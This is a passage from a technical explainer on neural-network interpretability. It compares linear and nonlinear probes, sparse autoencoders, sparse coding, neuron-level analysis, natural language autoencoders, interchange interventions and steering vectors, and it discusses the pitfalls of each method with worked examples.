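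The same question affects one of Steier's results about geometry. After composition was removed, ridge regression predicted an electronic property, the HOMO–LUMO gap, from ANI-2x with an R² of 0.331, while a neural network reached 0.784. Steier concludes that ANI-2x encodes rich geometric information nonlinearly. But composition alone explains 0.389 of the gap's variance. If the neural network's predictions were independent of composition, the shares of variance explained by the network and by composition could add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.17. The network must therefore have relied partly on composition, so the difference between 0.784 and 0.331 does not measure nonlinear geometry.

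Comparing molecules with the same formula avoids the problem, because composition can't distinguish them. Steier trained a linear classifier on the difference between the residuals of two such molecules to predict which has the larger gap. It was right for 94.6% of pairs with the best model and 66.5% with the worst, compared with 52.5% using the part of the activation that the regression had removed. If a nonlinear probe passed the same test, that would be evidence that geometry is stored nonlinearly.

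## What sparse autoencoders and other decompositions recover

Unlike regression and erasure, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a label for each feature under study, so it can find features that nobody thought to label. It learns a large set of directions from the activations and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. But an SAE builds in assumptions about how the network writes and reads features, and these limit what it can find.

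### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a code c with m entries, called latents, where m is usually many times the number of entries in h:

c = σ(W·(h − b) + e)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

ĥ = b + c₁·d₁ + … + c_m·d_m

Training chooses the matrix W, the constant vectors b and e, and the dictionary of directions d₁, …, d_m. The function σ sets most latents to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps only the k largest, and in a JumpReLU SAE it keeps each latent that exceeds its own learned threshold. The training loss is the squared error |h − ĥ|², and JumpReLU SAEs add a penalty on the number of active latents. To interpret a latent, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most.

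A sparse autoencoder's decoder uses the formula for linearly written features, a sum of feature directions in which each latent is a feature's strength. The encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the activations, so it resembles m linear probes, one per latent.

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without having a latent for every feature. In the idealised version of BlueDot's puzzle, the position u along the food axis is 1 or 2 for texts about food and −1 or −2 for other texts, and an absolute value of 1 marks a country. Two latents, max(0, u) and max(0, −u), are enough to reconstruct all four positions exactly. The first is active for food and the second for everything else, so neither represents country. But their sum is |u|, so a linear probe trained on the latents can detect countries without error. Because the encoder is nonlinear, a linear probe on an SAE's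 latents is a nonlinear probe on the activation.

SAEs need the same controls as probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A researcher can check for this by training a second SAE on an untrained copy of the network.

### The error that an SAE leaves

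SAEs of language models don't reconstruct activations perfectly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of the error is nonlinear. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open language models, and about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted a linear regression to predict the error vector, h − ĥ, from the activation h, and scored it on held-out activations.

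If an SAE lacks a latent for a linearly readable feature, its error contains that feature's strength times a fixed direction, and the regression can predict that part of the error. The R² ranged from 15% to 72%, which the paper summarises as about half of the error. It was lower for SAEs with more latents and for those with more latents active at once. Shrinkage, where SAEs reconstruct activations slightly too short, explains only part of the predictable error. It would make the error a fixed fraction of h, but the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with h.

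The regression splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction, a linear error that the regression predicts, and a remainder that Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error. For example, if an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts half of that, the nonlinear error is 10% of the variance. If a larger SAE leaves 15% and the regression predicts a third of it, the nonlinear error is still 10%. In one middle layer of each of two Gemma models, the researchers compared SAEs with similar numbers of active latents and found that the nonlinear error stayed about constant as the SAEs grew, while the linear error shrank. In four other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, though few SAEs were available there.

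Error is called "nonlinear" when a linear regression on the activation cannot predict it. An encoder can produce such error from a linear feature. Suppose a feature's strength is 0, 1, 2 or 3 equally often, the network writes it along one direction, and the encoder's threshold removes the value 1. The error is then 0, 1, 0 and 0. The best linear prediction explains about 7% of its variance, so the other 93% counts as nonlinear error. In the puzzle example, by contrast, a feature that no linear probe can read leaves no error. The size of the nonlinear error is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the amount of nonlinearly stored information.

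The two kinds of error still appear to differ. Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose linear and nonlinear error were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. Both kinds of error matter to the network's predictions, since adding either one back to the original SAE's reconstruction reduced the damage to those predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error added.

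To test whether the encoder caused the error, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary but searched for a better code for every activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is unlikely to explain all of the error. However, the search used the same dictionary and the same number of active latents, so it could not correct wrong directions in the dictionary or restore weak features left out by the limit on active latents.

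The linear error matters when choosing between an SAE and a linear probe, because the probe may detect a feature in this part of the activation even though the SAE has no latent for it. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error to much larger SAEs, it levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain.

### Features that are written linearly but not readable linearly

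A linear probe may fail to recover features that a network encodes linearly, as in the earlier example of the activation x₁ + 2x₂. With superposition, this can happen even when only some of the features are active at once.

Suppose three features share two dimensions, with writing directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), spaced 120 degrees apart. Each strength zᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and at most two features are active at once. The label is whether z₁ exceeds 0.5. The strengths (0.6, 1, 0) give the activation (0.1, 0.87), and the strengths (0.6, 0, 1) give (0.1, −0.87). Both are labeled "yes". The midpoint of these two activations, (0.1, 0), comes from the strengths (0.1, 0, 0) and is labeled "no". A linear probe's score at the midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so a probe that classifies both ends correctly must misclassify the midpoint.

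The activation nevertheless determines all three strengths. Projecting it onto each direction and multiplying by two thirds gives the readings

rᵢ = zᵢ − (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3

Each reading is too low by the same amount, because the other features interfere with it. At least one feature is inactive, so its reading, which is the smallest, shows how large the correction must be:

zᵢ = rᵢ − min(r₁, r₂, r₃)

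For z₁, this equals max(0, r₁ − r₂, r₁ − r₃). It takes the larger of two weighted sums, whereas a latent in an ordinary SAE applies a threshold to only one. So even an SAE with the right decoder would compute some of these strengths wrongly.

The number of dimensions that Garg and colleagues derive for linear and nonlinear reading also depends on m, the total number of features. Let k again be the largest number of features active at once. If the reader can use any method, a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If the reader must recover every feature to within a fixed error ε using a weighted sum, k²·log m dimensions are enough and at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary, both up to constant factors.

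For a million features with 20 active at once, ignoring the constants, the classical formula gives about 220 dimensions. The two formulas for linear reading give about 5,500 and 1,400. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear reading still allows superposition, but it restricts how many features can be active together.

The square comes from interference. If bᵢ is the reading direction for feature i, the probe returns

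bᵢ·h = Σⱼ zⱼ·(bᵢ·aⱼ)

With bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, every other active feature adds its overlap to the reading. When k features are active, keeping each overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the total below ε. The largest overlap among m random directions in d dimensions is about √(log m/d), so with random directions d has to grow as k²·log m/ε². The lower bound shows that choosing the directions more carefully can't reduce this much. If d is too small, some feature must have at least 2k others that overlap with its reading direction by more than ε/k. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so when those k features are active together, they add up to an error of more than ε.

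Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear classifiers for yes/no features. They conclude that adding a constant and an activation function to each reading doesn't greatly increase the number of features a layer can store. The encoder of a JumpReLU SAE has this form, so its limit is nearly the same as that of a set of linear probes.

### Solving for the code on each input

Sparse coding avoids this limit by solving a separate optimisation problem for each activation instead of computing the code in one pass. Given a dictionary D whose columns are the directions, it looks for the code that minimises

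½·|h − D·c|² + λ·Σᵢ|cᵢ|

The second term favours codes with few active latents. A standard algorithm, FISTA, starts from a code of zeros. At each step it adjusts every latent to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks all of them slightly towards zero.

Repeatedly adjusting the latents corrects for overlap between their directions. Suppose two directions of length one have an overlap of 0.5, and the true strengths are 2 and 1. Projecting the activation onto each direction gives 2.5 and 2, because each result includes half of the other feature's strength. Matching pursuit, which some SAEs use as an encoder, picks the stronger latent first, subtracts its contribution and then computes the second. It gets 2.5 and 0.75 because it never revises the first value. FISTA keeps adjusting both values, which converge close to 2 and 1 if λ is small.

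*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) compared linear probes, SAEs and sparse coding on simulated activations whose true features were known. Each input had k of m features active, with random strengths, and a random matrix mapped them into fewer than m dimensions. One experiment used 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions. That number of dimensions is about 2k·ln(m/k), which is roughly where sparse coding began to succeed in the paper's tests.

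The label was whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. Whenever this feature was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A classifier that relied on those other features would therefore do well in training but fail on the new combinations in the test data.

With the true dictionary, sparse coding followed by a linear classifier reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the activations contained enough information. When sparse coding also had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With thousands of features, it failed to learn the right directions and was less accurate than the linear probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any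 size, and more training data did not change this.

An SAE could fail because of its one-pass encoder or because of its dictionary. The paper's revised version, from October, includes experiments that separate the two causes, and they point to the dictionary. Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the SAE's dictionary made no meaningful difference, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. Engels and colleagues also gained little by improving the codes for existing dictionaries. On this evidence, a better encoder helps only if the dictionary is already good. The paper's published abstract, from August 2026, had instead attributed the failure to the encoder and reported that solving for each code helped substantially even with an SAE's dictionary.

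Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained classifiers on eight text-classification datasets using activations from two language models. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Linear probe on activations | SAE codes | Sparse coding with a learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding beat the linear probe on six of the eight datasets for Gemma, but by only 0.17 percentage points on average. The training and test texts came from the same distribution, so this comparison doesn't test how the methods handle new combinations of features, where the differences in the simulation were large. For ordinary classification with labels, these results give little reason to replace a linear probe.

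### Decompositions for curved structure

Sparse coding assumes that each feature has one fixed direction. A circular feature doesn't, but an SAE can approximate it with several latents. If the seven weekdays lie on a circle, an SAE with one latent per day can reconstruct each day's activation exactly, with only one latent active at a time. Four latents, one for each direction along the two axes, can also reconstruct the whole circle exactly, but two are usually active at once. A strong sparsity penalty therefore favours the seven day latents.

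A continuous quantity, such as the time of day, has no natural set of points to assign to latents. If m latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle and only the best one is active, the unexplained share of the variance is

½ − (m/4π)·sin(2π/m)

The error is 5.0% for 8 latents, 1.3% for 16 and 0.3% for 32, so larger SAEs can keep reducing it by cutting the circle into narrower arcs. A researcher who reads the latents one at a time sees a list of specific times and may not notice that they form a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* addressed this by grouping latents with similar directions and plotting the part of the activation that each group reconstructs.

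An autoencoder can also be designed to represent curved structure. If its units are planes instead of single directions, one unit with two coordinates can represent the whole circle. A bilinear encoder computes each latent as the product of two weighted sums, (u·h)·(v·h), like a rank-one quadratic probe. Two such latents together give the squared distance from the centre of a plane, which is the signal that encoded "country" in BlueDot's network. The extra freedom makes the result harder to interpret, because two unrelated linear features also fill a plane. The researcher has to check that the activations form a ring or another shape within it.

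In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for interactions between features, as the product terms in the earlier regression did, but without labels. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The second model had a linear part and a part that used products of pairs of latents. Learning a separate weight vector for each of the 1.25 billion pairs would have been impractical, so the second model learned 300 numbers per latent and combined them to get the effect of each pair.

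The second model reduced the error by 23.4% compared with a version of the SAE limited to its 250 strongest latents. The linear part accounted for 95.5% of the correction and the products for 4.5%. The linear part is not evidence of interactions, because adding a linear function of the latents to a linear decoder gives another linear decoder. "Linear" here means linear in the latents, whereas Engels and colleagues' regression predicted the error as a linear function of the activation.

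Training all the parts together reduced the error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE, but the combined model also had more parameters. Claflin also measured how far the network's predictions shifted when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. The linear part alone reduced this shift by 50.9%, the products alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding the products to the linear part gained about one percentage point. This suggests pairwise interactions explain little of what this SAE missed, though the result covers one layer of one small model, and higher-order interactions may behave differently.

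### The network's own neurons

Several groups argued in late 2026 that researchers can often skip the learned dictionary and directly study the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. Each neuron computes a number from the activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation passed to the next layer. The fixed vectors therefore already form a dictionary of the directions in which the block writes its output, and the neurons' contributions sum exactly to that output.

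Neurons can also compute nonlinear functions of the activation. In many recent language models, a neuron computes s(p)·q, where p and q are two weighted sums of the activation and s is the smooth function SiLU, which satisfies s(p) − s(−p) = p. A second neuron with the signs of both sums flipped computes s(−p)·(−q), so the two outputs add up to p·q. Two such neurons can therefore multiply any two linearly decodable features, as the pair of ReLU neurons did for the exclusive or.

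Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers overestimated this problem. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) had one main job, and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on the definition of one job.

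Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons respond to. A judge model then used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random texts. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching that neuron off. These results mainly concern strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range.

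*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because larger models have many more neurons. A larger model may therefore be sparser in relative terms and still take more work to explain. The post also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active block untouched. If that block is counted, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

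Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at neurons' outputs as well as the inputs that activate them. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

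Even when each neuron is easy to describe, a feature may not have its own neuron. In the earlier table of logical functions, the neurons "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" are each easy to describe, but the exclusive or appears only in their sum. A method that ignores weak activations can also miss a feature spread thinly over many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. These neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. Neurons are therefore useful for finding unknown features, but a trained probe is still the better test for a known one.

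### Descriptions in natural language

A natural language autoencoder represents an activation as text instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from that description. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the texts that produced the activations, then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. The autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

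Because both parts are language models, the method can handle features stored in almost any form. This flexibility is also its main weakness as a test of how a network stores a feature. If an activation contains enough information to identify the text, the verbaliser, like a powerful probe, can infer properties of the text that the original network never computed. The paper's evaluations don't rule this out, since a language model that saw the full text would probably also score well on them. A description that mentions a feature therefore doesn't show whether the feature was linearly readable, or even whether the network computed it. The method also rescales every activation to length 1, so it misses features stored in the length, as the CLAP probes do.

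The descriptions contain many false claims about the input, and training for better reconstruction did not make these claims less common. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

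The verbaliser could also have learned to encode hidden information in its wording, which would let the reconstructor succeed even if the readable content were wrong. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the text's ordinary meaning. A researcher can therefore take candidate features from these descriptions, then label new examples and compare linear and nonlinear probes to find out how the network stores those features.

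## Testing whether the network uses the signal

A probe can show that an activation contains information about a feature, but later layers may not use that information. Suppose the next layer reads the activation only through a weight matrix W, and the network writes a feature along a direction n for which W·n = 0. A probe can read the feature perfectly, but changing the feature's strength does not change any sum in the next layer, and so cannot change the output. In BlueDot's network, a linear probe could read "country" from 53 neurons just before the ReLU set them to zero. The exclusive ors that Marks found in Llama-2-13B may also be side effects that no later layer uses.

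Researchers test whether the network uses a feature by editing the activation and observing the output. They can remove the feature or replace its value with the one from another input.

### Removing the feature

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed the removal test. They erased a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how the predictions changed. If the model relied on the property, its predictions should get worse. They found that a high probe score did not mean that the model used the property to predict words.

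Predictions can also get worse because the eraser deleted too much. When used to remove part-of-speech information, INLP deleted nearly half of BERT's dimensions, which could harm predictions whatever those dimensions contained. Deleting the same number of random dimensions gives a baseline, and using an eraser that changes the representation less, such as LEACE, reduces the problem.

If the output stays the same, the eraser may not have removed the code that the network uses. In the idealised version of BlueDot's puzzle, where country has zero covariance with the activation, LEACE changes nothing, so the output stays the same even though the network depends on country. A removal test for a curved code has to target the curve, as the plane solver did by averaging out two dimensions.

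### Replacing the feature's value

The replacement test, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher takes the part of the source's activation that supposedly holds the feature, copies it into the base's activation, and runs the rest of the network.

For example, adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one to the tens column, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If part of a model's activation encodes the carry, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. This test is more demanding than removing the signal, since random damage would rarely produce exactly 81.

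The researcher proposes an algorithm, with variables such as the carry, and derives the predictions from it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the underlying theory, causal abstraction, which holds that a network implements an algorithm if edits to parts of the network have the same effects as edits to the matching variables. A common test case is hierarchical equality, where the network takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results.

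In one small network trained on this task, researchers found no sets of neurons that corresponded to the two intermediate results, but they found directions that did after rotating the activation space. Distributed alignment search, which the *Velocity Ring* solution used on BlueDot's puzzle, learns such a rotation. It trains an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation into an equally long list of coordinates. The method computes the coordinates for both inputs, replaces some of the base input's coordinates with the source input's, and applies the inverse of φ to get an edited activation. Training adjusts φ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's, while the network stays frozen.

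If φ is a rotation and the researcher swaps a single coordinate, the edited activation is

h′ = h_b + (v·(h_s − h_b))·v

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations and v is a direction of length one. Swapping two coordinates replaces the position in a whole plane.

A swap with a linear map can succeed even if the feature is not linearly decodable. In BlueDot's network, replacing the position in the plane also replaces the distance from the centre, so the country prediction should follow the source even though no linear probe can decode country. But the swap also replaces the direction from the centre, which carries food and sentiment. To change only the distance, the alignment map φ has to convert the position into a distance and an angle, which a linear map cannot do. Curved codes are therefore a good reason to allow nonlinear alignment maps.

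### What happens when the map can be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that allowing every invertible map makes the test nearly empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
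- The network has enough neurons, computed in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second one if we ignore rounding.

A simplified construction shows why the theorem is plausible. Suppose the algorithm has one yes/no variable, and φ gives each activation two coordinates: the variable's value and a number that identifies the input. If the base and source have the same value, the swap changes nothing, and the network's answer is already right because it solves the task. If the values differ, the swap produces a combination that no real input has, such as "yes" with the number of a "no" input. The inverse of φ can send this combination to any unused activation, including one that produces the answer the algorithm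 predicts. The third assumption guarantees that an activation with that answer exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an output.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such a map from limited data, which the theorem does not establish. They trained maps of increasing complexity, starting with a small network for hierarchical equality. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which had suggested that the intermediate results were easiest to find in earlier layers. With a nonlinear map, a ten-layer invertible neural network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object, however, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind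 of map, probably because even the nonlinear map was too small.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they cannot solve the task, so the problem also occurs in practice outside the cases the theorem covers.

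The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began, while a linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy. Simpler nonlinear maps succeeded later in training. The complexity a map needs may therefore be more informative about a network than the best score any map can reach.

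### Requiring generalization or limiting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to Hilary Putnam and John Searle's argument in the philosophy of mind that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They reply that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm being a good explanation of its behaviour. A good explanation also predicts what the network will do with new inputs. If a network really compares pairs of objects, for example, the same account should work when the objects are arrows instead of faces.

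The maps that fitted untrained language models fail this kind of test. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test texts, interchange intervention accuracy on the test texts was low, probably because the map had learned which activations produce particular names. A random split did not reveal this because the same names appeared in both the training and test texts. Researchers therefore need to hold out whole categories of values, such as names or objects, as well as individual examples.

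The other proposal is to limit the map, usually to linear functions. Geiger and colleagues see some reason for this, since a simple map is more likely to pick out parts that the network uses. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as the same price question in another currency. But they expect the right limit to vary between systems and tasks. A test that allows only linear maps also cannot isolate a radius from an angle, so a researcher who uses one to study a curved code assumes an answer in advance.

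Sutter and colleagues point out that the dispute over probe complexity has returned with alignment maps. A flexible alignment map may compute the output itself, just as a flexible probe may compute the label. The problem is worse for interventions because a probe only reads the activation, whereas an alignment map also determines the edited activation. It can therefore cause behaviour the network would never have produced on its own.

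Researchers can still use remedies from probing here. They can report scores for maps of several sizes, train the maps again on an untrained copy of the network, and try to fit an arbitrary algorithm, much as Hewitt and Liang fitted arbitrary labels. If the arbitrary algorithm fits just as well, the original score is no evidence that the network implements the proposed algorithm.

### Linear maps can also mislead

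Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that limiting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. If φ is any invertible linear map and the researcher swaps one coordinate, the edited activation is

h′ = h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b))·w

with r·w = 1. The map reads the difference between the inputs along r and writes it along w. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, but a general linear map does not, so it can connect two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the network.

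Suppose an activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the model predicts a plural verb if n is positive. The gender entry g has no effect on the verb. All the subjects are singular, with n = −1. Let r = (1, 0.5) and w = (0, 2). With "the man" as base and "the woman" as source, the difference is (2, 0), the reading is 2 and the edit adds (0, 4). The new activation is (−1, 3), so the model predicts a plural verb. The map turned a difference in g into a change in n, which created the effect of gender on the verb that the intervention seems to show.

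The paper calls the result a parasite feature and proves that suitable linear maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues rotated the activation, then applied an invertible linear map to two of its coordinates. These combined maps are only slightly more flexible than a rotation, but they made gender appear to control verb number in the language model Pythia-1b.

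A more realistic case was the carry in two-digit addition, which an interpretability benchmark had proposed as a genuine variable. Rotations failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. To see why, the researchers moved activations to many points in the plane the map had learned and recorded the model's answers. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the perpendicular diagonal changed the answer by ten. For the grammatical number of a subject, which is a genuine feature, the inputs instead already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

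They then deleted the plane, which lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy after deleting random planes averaged 99.12%. Changing the plane could therefore change the answer, but the model barely needed the plane to compute it. This is strong evidence against the carry interpretation but not conclusive, because language models can compensate when one of their parts is disabled. The same carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry should not do.

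Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which the edit writes along a direction that stays inactive on real inputs. In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that a genuine feature may partly overlap with directions that don't affect later layers, so an edit that includes them is not necessarily misleading. With a parasite feature, however, the writing direction can be active on ordinary inputs, so the edited activation may look normal, in which case a check for unusual activations will not catch the error.

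### One direction with four effects

Steering is a simpler intervention. The researcher pushes a language model's answers towards a chosen behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it generates text. If features are linear in Olah's sense, a longer vector should produce more of the same behaviour, and the sum of two vectors should produce both behaviours.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) contradicts both predictions with experiments on widely used language models. Hewitt used gradient descent to find the vectors, with a training objective that rewarded the desired responses and penalised large changes to the model's output probabilities.

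In the first experiment, one direction v steered a model towards four different tasks, such as writing responses that another language model would judge negative in sentiment. The task depended only on the strength of v. Adding α₁·v produced only the first behaviour, α₂·v only the second, and so on. This breaks the rule that strength corresponds to intensity. In the second experiment, v₁ and v₂ each steered towards a different task, but v₁ + v₂ steered towards an unrelated third task, which breaks the rule that adding vectors combines their features.

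Ordinary layers can easily behave like this. If α is the strength along a direction, three ReLU neurons can compute

max(0, α − 1) − 2·max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

which is 1 at α = 2 and 0 at α = 1 or at any value of 3 or more. A layer with several such groups can trigger a different behaviour at each strength. Similarly, if a and b are the strengths along v₁ and v₂, the neurons max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a) and max(0, a + b − 1) respond respectively to v₁ alone, v₂ alone and the two together at strength 1.

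In both of these constructions, a linear probe can read α, a and b without error. The network stores them linearly but uses them nonlinearly. Storage concerns how activations vary across real inputs, and use concerns how the output changes when the activation moves. In BlueDot's network, the activation stores country nonlinearly. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a similar distinction that Park and colleagues draw between measuring a concept with a linear probe and changing it with a steering vector. Hewitt's experiments concern use and do not identify any feature that linear probes miss.

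A defender of the hypothesis can object that the vectors are unnatural, because gradient descent searched a very large number of directions for one with these effects, and the model may never use that direction on real text. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives, such as SAE directions and differences between mean activations, are no more natural. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are also odd, and vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

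Other work gives this reply some support. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT and split each steering vector into SAE features. The feature for the vector's concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. SAEs miss some features, so this does not prove that the vectors are wrong, but it makes SAE directions a doubtful standard of naturalness. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the observation that the same vector can work on one input and fail on another.

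Hewitt's results are therefore good evidence that a vector's success at steering does not show that it is a feature, and that its effect at one strength or in one combination does not predict its effect at other strengths or in other combinations. They are weaker evidence about the features the model computes, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. To test whether the nonlinear use matters when the model runs normally, a researcher could measure how far real inputs vary along v and check whether the four strengths fall within that range.

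### A checklist for editing a curved code

These checks apply to a proposed code such as a radius, a ring or a band.

1. **Move along the code.** To change a radius, keep the angle fixed, as the plane solver did with BlueDot's network. A straight path between opposite points on a ring passes through the centre, where the activation may mean something else.
2. **Stay near real activations.** Compare the distance from each edited activation to its nearest real neighbour with the usual distance between real neighbours. Where possible, copy the new value from a real input that matches the base in its other features. Start with small edits, because a large one may trigger a different behaviour.
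3. **Check side effects.** Record the network's other outputs as well as the target. *SteeringControl* (2025) found that steering Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards one behaviour could severely affect others, depending on the method, model and behaviour. For language models, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends small versions of standard benchmarks and a measurement of how well the model still predicts high-quality text.
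4. **Compare with random edits of equal size.** Draw them from the dimensions in which the activations actually vary, since edits along unused dimensions make a weak baseline. Add edits of the same length that should leave the feature unchanged. For example, moving a point from radius 2 to radius 1 covers a distance of 1, and so does rotating it by about 29 degrees at radius 2. If only the radius matters, the rotation should have no effect.
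5. **Test removal as well as replacement.** If swapping the value changes the output but deleting the code does no more harm than deleting random dimensions, the edit may have created a connection that the network does not use.
6. **Test any learned map on new values and on an untrained network.** Hold out whole categories, such as names. A map that works equally well on random weights gives no evidence about what training produced.

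## How often linear probes miss signal in trained networks

A linear probe missed "country" in BlueDot's network, but BlueDot probably trained the network to make that happen. In ordinary networks, some researchers have found curved codes while working out how a network solves a task, and others have run linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations. Neither kind of evidence directly measures the share of features that linear probes miss, partly because a linear probe can often read a curved code.

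### Circles for weekdays and months

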